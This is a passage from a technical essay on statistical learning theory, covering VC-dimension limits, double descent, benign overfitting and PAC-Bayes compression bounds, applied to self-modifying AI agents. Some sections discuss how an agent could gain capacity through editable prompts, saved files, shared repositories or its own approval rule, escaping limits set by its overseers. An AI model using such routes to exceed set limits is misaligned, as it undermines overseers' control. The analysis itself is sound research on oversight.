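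Such an edit never makes the fit worse, and it always increases the capacity term. The agent can calculate this from the evidence it has, so it makes the edit, and then the same reasoning applies to the next one. The process continues even as the rewards shrink, because any increase is enough. If g(d) = d/(d + 1), for example, going from a VC dimension of 10 to 11 raises g only from 0.909 to 0.917, and the agent still makes the edit.

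This proof depends on a utility that rewards capacity itself. Wang and colleagues call such a utility "reasonable", but many systems do not have one. A developer could introduce one by accident, for example by rewarding an open-ended learner for the number of skills in its library.

Without the capacity term, growth on a fixed sample stops once the learner fits all its data. A polynomial learner with m distinct points needs a degree of at most m − 1 to fit any labels, so it gains nothing by going beyond a VC dimension of m. At that dimension the guarantee is already worthless, because the uniform convergence bound, with a constant of 1, allows a gap of more than 1. The stopping point can rise as the sample grows. Endless growth on fixed evidence therefore requires a reward for capacity, but a learner can reach more capacity than its evidence supports just by trying to fit the data.

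### Too little memory

A learner can also lose its guarantee by having too little memory. Wang and colleagues give the example of thresholds on the whole numbers, where each rule answers "yes" above some cut-off. This class has VC dimension 1, so an ordinary computer with as much memory as it needs can learn it from a modest number of cases. A machine with a fixed, finite memory cannot. Their proof uses the pigeonhole principle (if there are more items than boxes, two items must share a box). A short version runs as follows:

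1. Suppose the learner's memory has N possible states, however much data it sees. Its final state determines which rule it uses, so it can end up with at most N different rules.
2. For each whole number, write down the answers that these N rules give. There are at most 2^N possible lists of answers, so among any 2^N + 1 numbers, two must have the same list. Call the smaller one a and the larger one b.
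3. Every rule the learner could end up with gives a and b the same answer, but a threshold with its cut-off between them gives them different answers.
4. If the source draws a and b equally often and labels them by that threshold, the learner will be wrong half the time, no matter how many cases it has seen.

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) supports this with a result about information instead of memory. If inputs come from a range of n numbers and a learner always outputs a threshold consistent with its sample, the information its output carries about the sample must grow at least as fast as log log n. An infinite range would therefore require unlimited information. A memory of B bits can carry at most B bits, so a learner with a fixed memory must fail once the range is large enough.

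These results matter little in practice for thresholds, because the required memory grows very slowly. According to *A General Memory-Bounded Learning Algorithm* (2017), a learner can manage with about log n bits when the labels contain no errors. If the rule is "yes" up to some cut-off, the learner only has to remember the largest number it has seen labelled "yes". For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 bits. The pigeonhole argument rules out a learner with five bits of memory (32 states) only when the range exceeds about 4.3 billion numbers.

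The example still shows that limiting memory is different from limiting VC dimension. Thresholds on a billion numbers have VC dimension 1, but a learner needs about 30 bits to record which threshold it has chosen. Someone who limits memory to limit capacity could prevent the learner from storing even a very simple rule.

### How much the theorem settles

A self-modifying learner with an unlimited reachable family loses the distribution-free guarantee, but it can still learn. Structural risk minimization can give it a weaker, non-uniform guarantee, as long as it cannot change the order and weights of its classes after seeing the data.

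Taken literally, the theorem's condition also holds for every physical machine, because a machine with finite storage can represent only finitely many rules. *Understanding Machine Learning* uses this fact to estimate sample sizes. If a computer stores each of a class's p adjustable parameters in 64 bits, the class contains at most 2^(64p) rules. A finite class cannot shatter more points than the base-2 logarithm of its size, so this class has a VC dimension of at most 64p. Even the sine rules, whose VC dimension is infinite when their one parameter can take any real value, have a VC dimension of at most 64 on such a computer.

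For a whole machine, the same calculation gives a finite but very large number. One terabyte of storage is about 8 trillion bits, so the VC dimension is at most 8 trillion. The standard bound for finite classes then requires about 280 trillion independent cases to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. An agent that can rent more storage can raise even this figure. The practical danger is therefore a finite VC dimension so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee about performance. This does not prove that performance will be poor, and very large neural networks often generalize well even when such bounds are uninformative.

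The assumption about the data is harder to satisfy. Wang and colleagues allow a learner to draw more cases at random, to use a split chosen in advance, or to take a subsample without looking at the labels. A learner that practises only on the tasks it failed breaks these conditions, because its sample no longer represents the source. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that the selection made rarer, but not for kinds that the learner never keeps.

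An agent's actions can also change the source of its cases. When a coding agent adds its changes to a shared repository, later tasks involve the code it wrote. Its users may start giving it harder problems once it handles the easy ones. Limiting capacity does not help, because even a single fixed rule, which has VC dimension 0, can be right on every case from the old source and wrong on every case from the new one.

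### What counts as part of a coding agent

The theorem concerns yes-or-no rules, but it can also apply to a coding agent if the answer for each task is whether the agent solves it. The possible versions of the agent shatter a set of tasks if, for every subset, some version solves every task in that subset and none of the others.

Saving answers can raise an agent's VC dimension. Suppose an agent submits the saved answer to a task if it has one and fails otherwise. With room for n answers, it can solve any chosen set of up to n tasks, so its VC dimension is n, regardless of the size of the model that looks up the answers. The earlier example, with 500 independent tasks and a permitted gap of 0.1, gave a cap of 2, which this agent would reach with two saved answers.

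Freezing the model's weights does not limit capacity if the agent can still edit its prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt contains a program made of very simple instructions, such as moving along a tape, writing a 0 or a 1, or jumping to another instruction. The transformer writes out each step as it goes and reads its own output to keep track of where it is. If a conventional machine needs t steps, the transformer needs roughly t × log t steps.

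Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer by hand, assuming exact arithmetic and unlimited output length. A trained language model may be much worse at following a long program. The result still shows that the number of weights does not, in general, limit what an agent with editable text could become. It has the same structure as the counterexample to the first version of the boundary theorem. With a fixed prompt, the transformer is a single rule and has VC dimension 0, but the union over all prompts has infinite VC dimension.

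Capping the prompt's length restores a limit on the VC dimension. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each token adds about 16.6 bits. A prompt of up to 1,000 tokens therefore gives a VC dimension of at most about 16,600, if nothing else about the agent can change. If the agent can also save files and read them later, the limit must include those files.

More generally, what has to be counted is whatever can change in response to the data.

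| Part of the agent | What to count |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Every weight that training can still change |
| Prompts and notes | All text that the agent can write now and read later |
| Retrieval memory | Every entry that the agent can add, remove or reorder |
| Tools | The choice among ready-made tools, and the full code of any tool the agent writes |
| Saved skills | The code of each skill, and the ways in which the agent can combine them |
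| Calls to other models | The instructions the agent can save for them, anything they remember for the agent, and any changes to the models |
| Approval rule | Every edit that the rule could accept, including edits to itself |

A component adds capacity if its contents or the agent's way of using it can change, regardless of its size. One editable page adds capacity, whereas a database of a billion documents adds none if it stays the same and the agent always uses it in the same way. A frozen component counts as fixed only if the people who chose it did not use the test cases, so a language model trained on the benchmark's solutions does not count.

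Calls to other models make the boundary of the agent hard to draw. A second model that never changes is like any other fixed tool. But if a provider updates the second model, the agent's behaviour can change without any edit by the agent. If the second model keeps a record of earlier conversations, the agent can use that record as extra memory. The agent can also use an issue tracker or a shared repository this way, by writing something there and reading it back later.

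### Why separate limits do not add up

An agent's VC dimension can be much larger than the sum of its parts' VC dimensions, so setting a limit for each part does not guarantee that the agent stays within their total. For example, a program interpreter with no program to run always behaves in the same way, so its VC dimension is 0. Changing a text file that nothing reads has no effect on the agent's answers, so the file also contributes 0. But once the interpreter can run the file, the agent can use any rule whose program fits in it.

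Growth can also multiply when the agent edits several parts at once. For polynomial rules with n inputs and degree at most p, the VC dimension is the number of coefficients, which is the binomial coefficient "n + p choose p". Suppose an agent begins with 10 inputs and degree 1, which gives a VC dimension of 11. A retrieval system could supply 10 more inputs, and another edit could raise the degree to 2. The first change alone would raise the VC dimension to 21 and the second alone to 66, but both together would raise it to 231.

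| | Degree 1 | Degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs | 11 | 66 |
| 20 inputs | 21 | 231 |

The extra inputs alone add 10 to the VC dimension, and the higher degree alone adds 55, but together they add 220. Testing each edit separately against the original agent would seriously underestimate the combined effect, so Wang and colleagues require a joint reachable family when a learner can make several kinds of edit.

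A library of simple skills raises a similar problem. Suppose each skill is an interval on a line, drawn from a class with VC dimension 2, and the agent answers "yes" whenever any of its k skills does. The class of combined rules has VC dimension 2k, so limiting the complexity of each skill does not limit the complexity of the library unless the number of skills is also limited.

Even with both limits, adding up the VC dimensions of the skills can give the wrong total. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (2018) reports that combining k half-planes in this way gives a VC dimension of 2k + 1, which is 21 for ten half-planes. Adding their VC dimensions would give 30, a safe overestimate. For some other classes of VC dimension d, the combination has a VC dimension of order d × k × log k, which exceeds the sum, d × k, by a factor that grows without limit as k increases. *Exact VC-Dimensions of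 Certain Geometric Set Systems* (2025) notes that this also happens with half-spaces (the equivalent of half-planes) in four or more dimensions. Researchers took thirty years to settle that case, so it would be unwise to expect an exact figure for a library of Python functions.

Limits on the number of editable bits can be added together. If an agent has B editable bits in total, it has at most 2^B versions, however its parts interact. If each version is a single rule, the VC dimension of the whole family is at most B. Separate limits on the prompt, the saved code and the retrieval memory therefore limit the whole agent, as long as they are limits on storage and cover every place where the agent can save something.

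The drawback is that this count treats every possible version as equally available, including the vast number that would not run. One megabyte of editable text is 8 million bits, for which the bound for finite classes requires about 277 million independent tasks to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 at δ = 0.05. With 500 tasks, the same guarantee allows at most 550 possible versions, or about nine editable bits.

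## What very large networks show about limits on size

Classical bounds allow a learner very little capacity. The limit worked out above for 500 tasks was about nine editable bits. Successful neural networks far exceed such limits. Many are overparameterized, meaning they have enough adjustable parameters to fit their training data exactly, even if the labels are random. Yet when trained on the real labels, they do well on new cases. This is the main evidence against limiting a learner's size.

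### Networks that memorize random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They then trained the same networks, with the same settings, on a copy of the data with every label randomized. Random labels contain no general pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorizing.

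| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One-layer perceptron | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

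All four networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. They are similar in size and can all memorize, but their test accuracy on true labels ranges from 51% to 86%. Neither size nor the ability to memorize predicts which network will generalize.

The networks also memorized easily, taking only a small constant factor longer to train on random labels than on true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label by learning the real pattern and memorizing the exceptions, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

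The figures in the table come from training without explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights (weight decay) or randomly cropped copies of the images. Adding both raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on explicit regularization.

These results make the uniform convergence bound useless for such networks. A class that can produce any labelling of its 50,000 training cases has a capacity of at least 50,000. With a constant of 1, the bound then allows a gap of 1 or more. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also prove that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n cases with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as the Inception network has.

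The bound is still correct. It has to cover every possible source of data, including the one with random labels, where the Inception network's gap was about 90 percentage points. But the bound is the same for the source with true labels, where the gap was 14 points.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The textbook view covers only the first two stages, a U-shaped curve in which error falls while the model is too simple and rises once it starts to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) reports the full pattern in models of increasing size trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each model combined fixed random features, and training adjusted only the weight of each feature. Test error peaked at 10,000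 features, where the model could just fit every training case but had no predictive ability. With more features, test error fell again and ended up lower than at the bottom of the U.

The researchers found the same pattern in two-layer neural networks trained on 4,000 digits. With ten categories, the threshold for an exact fit was about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the pattern back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked it because they usually worked with small fixed sets of features or used regularization, which can hide the peak.

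In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) extended the finding to modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image network, and trained each version for up to 4,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomized, test error fell, rose and fell again as width increased. Without added label noise, the peak in test error flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10, but a peak appeared on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset even with clean labels. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports a similar experiment with five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, in which the peak grew as label noise increased from 0% to 10% to 20%.

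Nakkiran and colleagues also found two effects that do not involve changing the model's size:

- **Training time.** As a large network trained for longer on noisy labels, its test error could fall, rise and fall again. For medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data, it was better to stop early.
- **Amount of data.** More data moves the peak towards larger models, because fitting more cases takes a larger model. For some translation models, increasing the data from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences made test performance worse.

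"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of training examples on which it reaches a training error of about zero. The paper hypothesizes, without proof, that extra complexity reliably helps when this number is well below or well above the number of examples in the training set, but may hurt when the two are close. It doesn't formally define "well below" or "well above", and it sets the cut-off for "about zero" by rule of thumb.

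### Why the error peaks

A least-squares example with a single training case shows how a model can magnify an error in its training data. Suppose the true answer is always 0, but a measurement error makes the recorded answer 1. A model with one feature predicts by multiplying the feature by a weight. If the feature is 0.1 in this case, the only weight that fits is 10. On a new case where the feature is 1, the model predicts 10, so its error is ten times the original.

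If the model is given 99 more features, each either +1 or −1 on every case, many combinations of weights fit the training case. Least-squares software usually picks the combination with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives each new feature a weight of about 0.01 or −0.01. On a new case with random signs, these contributions mostly cancel, and the prediction is typically about 0.1 away from the truth. The larger model fits the error in the training case just as exactly as the smaller one, but its squared error on new cases is about a hundredth as large.

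With n training cases, the trouble comes when the number of features p is close to n. There is then only one exact fit, and it may need huge weights. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error caused by fitting noise, as a multiple of the noise variance, is p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. For 100 cases:

| Features | Expected error from fitted noise |
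|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

The first descent comes from learning real patterns, and this example has none, so it shows only the peak and the second descent. The formula also shows how extra data can hurt. A model with 102 features has an expected error of 0.11 with 10 cases, 100 with 100 cases and 0.11 again with 1,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect by fixing the number of features and varying the number of cases.

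Belkin and colleagues saw the same mechanism in their digit models, where the norm of the weights peaked at the same model size as the test error. In a separate illustration, they fitted ten points exactly with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The norm fell from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became smoother.

### When fitting noise is harmless

The table leaves out a drawback of very large models. If the answer depends equally on all the features, the smallest-norm fit captures on average only n/p of that dependence, which is 10% with 100 cases and 1,000 features. A very large model of this kind avoids severe overfitting to noise, but it also learns little of the real relationship.

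Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when a model can escape this cost. They consider how much the inputs vary in each direction. Fitting noise does almost no harm if a few directions of high variance carry the useful information and a very large number of low-variance directions can absorb the noise. Up to constants, the error from noise is

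k/n + n/R

where k is the number of high-variance directions and R is the effective number of low-variance ones. R is the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squared variances, so it equals the actual number if all the variances are the same.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 cases, ten directions with variance 1, and a million weak directions with equal variances that add up to 10. The expression gives 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, so the model fits all the noise but its predictions are barely worse. With only 2,000 weak directions, the expression gives 0.51. The total variance must also be small compared with the number of cases, or the weak directions absorb the useful information along with the noise.

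A cap on the number of parameters could remove the directions that make the noise harmless. But the theorem does not show that large models do better than a well-chosen small one. Ordinary least squares on the ten useful directions alone would have an error of about 0.01. The advantage of the large model is that nobody has to know in advance which ten directions matter.

The conditions are also demanding. When the inputs have infinitely many directions and their variances do not change with the sample size, Bartlett and colleagues find that fitting noise is harmless only if the variances decline across directions in a narrow range of ways. If the variance of direction k falls as 1/k^α, with a logarithmic correction, α must be exactly 1 and the correction must be large enough. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of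 cases. Whether a large model is safe therefore depends on the data, and a limit set without seeing the data cannot take this into account.

### What was wrong with counting parameters

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues conclude that VC dimension and similar measures cannot explain why large networks generalize. This conclusion is well supported, but it does not refute the theorems, which show only that a small hypothesis class is enough for a generalization guarantee.

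Another reading is that researchers plotted error against the wrong quantity. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cites Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar for the view that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models. Belkin and colleagues' experiment on random forests (averages of many decision trees) illustrates the problem. They first made a tree larger until it fitted the data, then held its size fixed and averaged increasing numbers of trees. The horizontal axis therefore measured tree size up to the peak in error and the number of trees after it. Averaging makes predictions smoother, so it is odd to count extra trees as more of the same kind of complexity.

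In the least-squares case, the norm of the weights is a better measure of complexity than the number of parameters. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) proves that a uniform convergence bound over all models below a certain norm can explain harmless overfitting in linear regression. The classical method therefore still works there if the class is limited by norm.

Wilson argues that older theory explains the whole puzzle. A learner can use a very flexible class of rules with a soft preference for simple solutions, instead of excluding complicated rules. Wilson's example is a high-degree polynomial in which a coefficient w on the term x^j adds a penalty of γ^j × w², where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x and 32,768 on x^15. The model fits a straight line if the data allow it and uses higher powers only when the data require them. A 150th-degree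 polynomial of this kind fits simple data sensibly but can also fit pure noise exactly, as the image networks did. In tests on three curves, a penalized 15th-degree polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial at every sample size.

This is close to the complexity penalty in structural risk minimization. Wilson relies on the same kind of guarantee as the description-length bound, and on related PAC-Bayes bounds. On this reading, large networks are evidence against hard caps on size, but not against penalizing complexity.

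Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to newer accounts that explain good generalization by the simplicity of an individual rule, such as its low norm or short description. Classical theory proves that a simple class of rules leads to good generalization, but they argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual rule to generalization. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

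The description-length bound is a theorem about individual rules, so the objection goes too far if it means that no such theorems exist. But the bound holds for any code fixed in advance, even one that gives short descriptions to strange rules. It can show that a particular trained network generalizes, but it does not explain why training found a network that is short in that code. The theorems about norms hold only under certain conditions on the data. The soft preference is therefore a good description of what successful networks do, but it does not guarantee that the next network will do the same.

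### Does the training method matter?

Many researchers have looked for the source of the preference for simple solutions in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few cases at a time. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) instead study an imaginary learner that picks at random from all the settings of a network's weights that fit the training data within some tolerance. No one could run this method in practice, but it has no preference for simple solutions.

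They prove that it can still generalize if a much smaller network would explain the data. Let the large network have width W and depth D, and the small one width w and depth d. With n training cases and correct labels, the share of new cases that the chosen network gets wrong is, with high probability, at most about

w × d × W × D / n

ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights.

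A large network can imitate a small one in a vast number of ways. In the example, ten units in each layer reproduce the small network, and the other 990 can always output zero. Weights that read from those 990 units have no effect, so about 99% of the weights in each layer after the first can take any value. Solutions that imitate the small network therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that fit the data but generalize badly, so a randomly chosen solution is likely to imitate the small network.

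This result shows that the architecture alone can supply a useful preference. However, the bound on error still grows with W and D, so it does not show that larger networks do better. Label noise also weakens the bound badly. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least of order W × ε, so at a width of 1,000 it becomes uninformative once about one label in a thousand is wrong.

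Experiments also suggest that the training method matters less than many people thought. Wilson cites Geiping and colleagues, who found that gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as the stochastic version, and Chiang and colleagues, who got competitive results even by guessing weights at random until some fitted the data. But the method does matter somewhat. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found a difference of 1.61 percentage points in generalization between training with small and large batches. The choice of architecture, by comparison, made a difference of 35 points in the experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues.

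### What this means for a cap on size

A cap on size can make generalization worse if it holds a learner near the peak. In the least-squares table, a cap at 102 features is far worse than one at 10 or at 10,000. A cap of one parameter per training case would keep a least-squares learner at the peak however much data it gets, because the cap rises with the data.

Caps derived from the uniform convergence bound are strict enough to avoid this problem. The earlier example allowed a VC dimension of about 2,500 with a million cases, which is far to the left of the peak. However, such a cap also excludes the large networks that do best. The danger arises when someone finds the strict cap unworkable and relaxes it until the learner can only just fit its data.

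A learner that grows in small steps can also miss the better models beyond the peak. If it starts to the left of the peak and keeps an increase in size only when its test error falls, it will stop at the bottom of the U, because every small step from there raises the error.

The peak is avoidable, since OpenAI's *Deep double descent* notes that it appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularization. It may also be uncommon in large language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* reports that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly may take about a billion parameters, because it has about a million images and a thousand categories. Many image networks were therefore still on the classical side of the peak. In an agent built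 on a language model, the peak is more likely to be a problem in small components that the agent fits itself, such as a scoring rule with 500 weights trained on 500 tasks.

### One large model and a system that keeps growing

Wang and colleagues accept that large networks often generalize well and write that capacity control is "not a claim that overparameterized models fail". They argue that self-modification is different. A single large model may benefit from training that favors good solutions and from well-behaved data, but a system that keeps accepting changes that increase its capacity, based on the same finite evidence, can eventually reach a point where no distribution-free guarantee is available.

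The mathematical part of this reply is correct but proves less than it seems to. Under the boundary theorem, a fixed network of finite VC dimension has a guarantee at some sample size, while a learner with an unlimited reachable family has no guarantee at any sample size. But at the sample sizes people actually have, the guarantee for a large fixed network is useless too. The Inception network reached 86% test accuracy after training on 50,000 images, too few to give it a useful guarantee. If the lack of a guarantee did not matter there, it is not obvious why it should matter for a system that grows.

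The better argument for treating large networks and self-modifying learners differently is that evidence from the first may not apply to the second. Large networks succeeded with architectures and training methods that people had refined over many years, so their success shows that these particular combinations work on these kinds of data. A learner that rewrites itself may move outside that range, where past successes are weak evidence of how it will perform. It also chooses its edits because they score well on limited evidence, so it can select a training method that scored well by chance, just as a learner can select a rule that fits its data by chance.

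A learner can still prefer simple solutions as it grows, provided it keeps the penalty on complexity. Wilson's polynomial, for example, could keep adding higher powers without much harm because the penalty increases with each power.

### When the learner changes its own training

A learner that can edit its training procedure could remove the preference for the smallest norm. In the example with one training case and 100 features, putting a weight of 10 on the first feature and 0 on the rest also fits the data exactly. This solution uses only one feature, so by one standard it is simpler than the smallest-norm solution, but its error can be a hundred times larger. An edit that replaced "smallest norm" with "fewest features" could turn a harmless fit into a harmful one without changing the hypothesis class or the training error.

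Large networks also have solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Since the Inception network can memorize arbitrary labels, some settings of its weights presumably classify CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images correctly and the 10,000 test images wrongly. Madhow and Wang's result suggests that such weights are rare when a small network explains the data, so most changes to the optimizer should be harmless. But their proof assumes that the weights are chosen at random from all those that fit the training data, so it does not cover a learner that searches through training procedures for a high score.

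Wang and colleagues give one guarantee for changes to training. For convex losses, as described earlier, the bound grows in proportion to M, the sum of the step sizes. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the bound for them has an extra factor of e^(βM), where β measures how sharply the loss can curve. If β is 1, raising M from 1 to 10 makes this bound about 81,000 times larger. The theorem also requires the sequence of steps to stay the same if one training case is replaced. A learner that adjusts its training in response to its own results violates this condition.

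Some experiments suggest that changing the training procedure can matter even when the network stays the same. Nakkiran and colleagues found that longer training could move a network onto the peak or past it, and that adding altered copies of the images moved the peak towards larger networks. A learner could make either change for good reasons and perform worse as a result. But in these experiments, as in Johannsen's, people chose the settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its own edits but could not change its model's weights or training, and Wang and colleagues report no experiments. None of this work measures whether the helpful preference persists when the learner controls its own training.

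Researchers could test this directly by letting a learner revise its training procedure many times using one fixed dataset, and measuring its error on fresh cases after each revision without showing it the results. A second copy of the same network would keep its original procedure. If the first learner's generalization gap widened with more revisions while the second's did not, that would directly support Wang and colleagues' concern. If the gaps stayed similar, that would suggest that the preference comes mainly from the architecture, and limiting architectural edits would then matter more than limiting changes to training.

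## Measuring the complexity of the solution instead of the size of the model

The same network can learn to recognize real images or memorize random labels, so we cannot tell from its size which it has done. The two outcomes differ in effective complexity, which is the complexity of the solution that training finds. Researchers have tried to measure this using the length of the shortest description they can find of the trained network, its weights, and how much it had to learn from its data. Someone overseeing a self-modifying learner would need this measurement before accepting a change, and would want a measure that the learner cannot lower without becoming simpler.

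### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound uses probability distributions over rules instead of a single rule. Someone chooses the first distribution, the prior P, before seeing the data. The learner produces the second, the posterior Q, after seeing them. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a standard version. With m training cases and probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

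average R(h) ≤ average R̂(h) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1))

- Both averages are over rules drawn from Q. The bound therefore applies to a predictor that draws a rule at random each time, not to one particular network.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules drawn from Q. It is zero if the data left the distribution unchanged, and it grows as Q concentrates on rules that were improbable under P.
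- The other terms matter little. With 50,000 cases and δ = 0.05, they add 0.013 when the divergence is zero.

If Q contains a single rule, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the penalty is almost the same as in the description-length bound. A less precise posterior has a smaller penalty. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves the mean to 1. If the network still works when that weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 2.3. If it works only with a standard deviation of 0.001 or less, the divergence is at least 6.9. Even at 2.3 per weight, the penalty for a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images is 4.8, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

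The choice of prior can decide whether the bound is useful. *Information on trajectories* (2026) reports an experiment on the 650-weight last layer of an image classifier with an error rate of 0.078 on held-out images. The bound was 41.7 with a prior centred on zero and 0.153 with one centred on the trained weights. The second prior was legitimate because the weights had been trained on different images, but the bound then measured little more than performance on fresh data.

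### Compressing a trained network

Lotfi and colleagues avoid a penalty for every weight by training a network that has a short description:

1. They pick a small number of random directions in the space of all possible weights. Training can move the weights only along these directions, so a few coordinates determine the whole network.
2. They round each coordinate to one of a few levels, which training also adjusts.
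3. They write the rounded coordinates in a code that uses fewer bits for the more common levels.

A random seed reproduces the directions, so the code need not list them. By Lotfi and colleagues' formula, 1,000 coordinates with four levels and an average of 1.5 bits each take about 1,600 bits. With 50,000 images, that adds about 0.11 to the measured error. Storing every weight of the Inception network that memorized CIFAR-10, at four bits each, would add 6.8. Using fewer directions shortens the code but raises the training error, so they search for the number of directions that best balances the two.

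Their bound on the CIFAR-10 error rate is 58.2%, compared with 90% for random guessing. Shuffling the pixels of every image made their networks less compressible, and training them first on another dataset made them more compressible. A network's compressed size therefore reflects how much structure it learned, unlike its number of weights.

A prior that has already learned from part of the data gives a much lower figure, 16.6%. But when Lotfi and colleagues simply tested such priors on the remaining data, they got bounds as good as or better than earlier data-dependent ones. They conclude that data-dependent bounds explain little about generalization.

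The lowest recent error bounds for image networks also rely mainly on fresh data. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, train a second network on a random part of the data, test it on the rest, and count how often it disagrees with the original network on unlabelled images. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, split the training data into five parts and train a network without each part in turn. They then classify each held-out image by the labels of the training images whose internal representations are nearest to its own. Their bound adds the error of this nearest-neighbour rule, the rule's disagreement with the network trained without that image's part, and that network's disagreement with one trained on all the data.

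| Method | Bound on CIFAR-10 error | Bound on CIFAR-100 error | Main source of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed without data | 58.2% | 94.6% | Short code |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data | 16.6% | 44.4% | Mostly fresh data |
| Bazinet and colleagues | 17.4% | Not reported | Fresh data and disagreement |
| Göring and colleagues | 12.4% | 44.6% | Fresh data and disagreement |

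The last two methods cover the original network, while those of Lotfi and colleagues cover a compressed one. The networks behind the figures of 12.4% and 44.6% had test errors of 4.3% and 19.4%. An ordinary test on the 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 test images would have bounded the first network's error at about 5.5%, so an overseer with enough fresh labelled cases has little need for any of these methods. The best image figures are also not evidence that simplicity produced the good performance.

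### Bounds for language models

Language models usually see each piece of text about once, and their training sets are enormous, so complexity penalties work better for them. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the average loss in predicting the next token:

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

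- C is the complexity per training token. It is approximately N × b × ln 2 / D for a model with N weights, b bits per weight and D training tokens.
- V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and ln V is the loss from guessing at random.
- Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token.
- √(2C) comes from mixing a little random guessing into the predictions, which keeps the largest possible loss finite.
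- The rounding loss is the rise in training loss when the weights have only b bits each.

Finzi and colleagues calculate a gap of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) between the training loss and the bound, for a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among 45. The terms for random guessing and smoothing contribute about 1.7 nats, so complexity accounts for most of the gap. The guarantee covers the next token after text from the training source, not the quality of whole texts the model writes.

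*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current bounds for models with billions of weights. Its code describes how to train a model instead of listing its weights. A "student" model generates candidate training texts from a known random seed, and a "teacher" that learns from real data selects which ones the student trains on. The code records only the selections, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. Anyone with the starting model, the seed and this record could rebuild the student.

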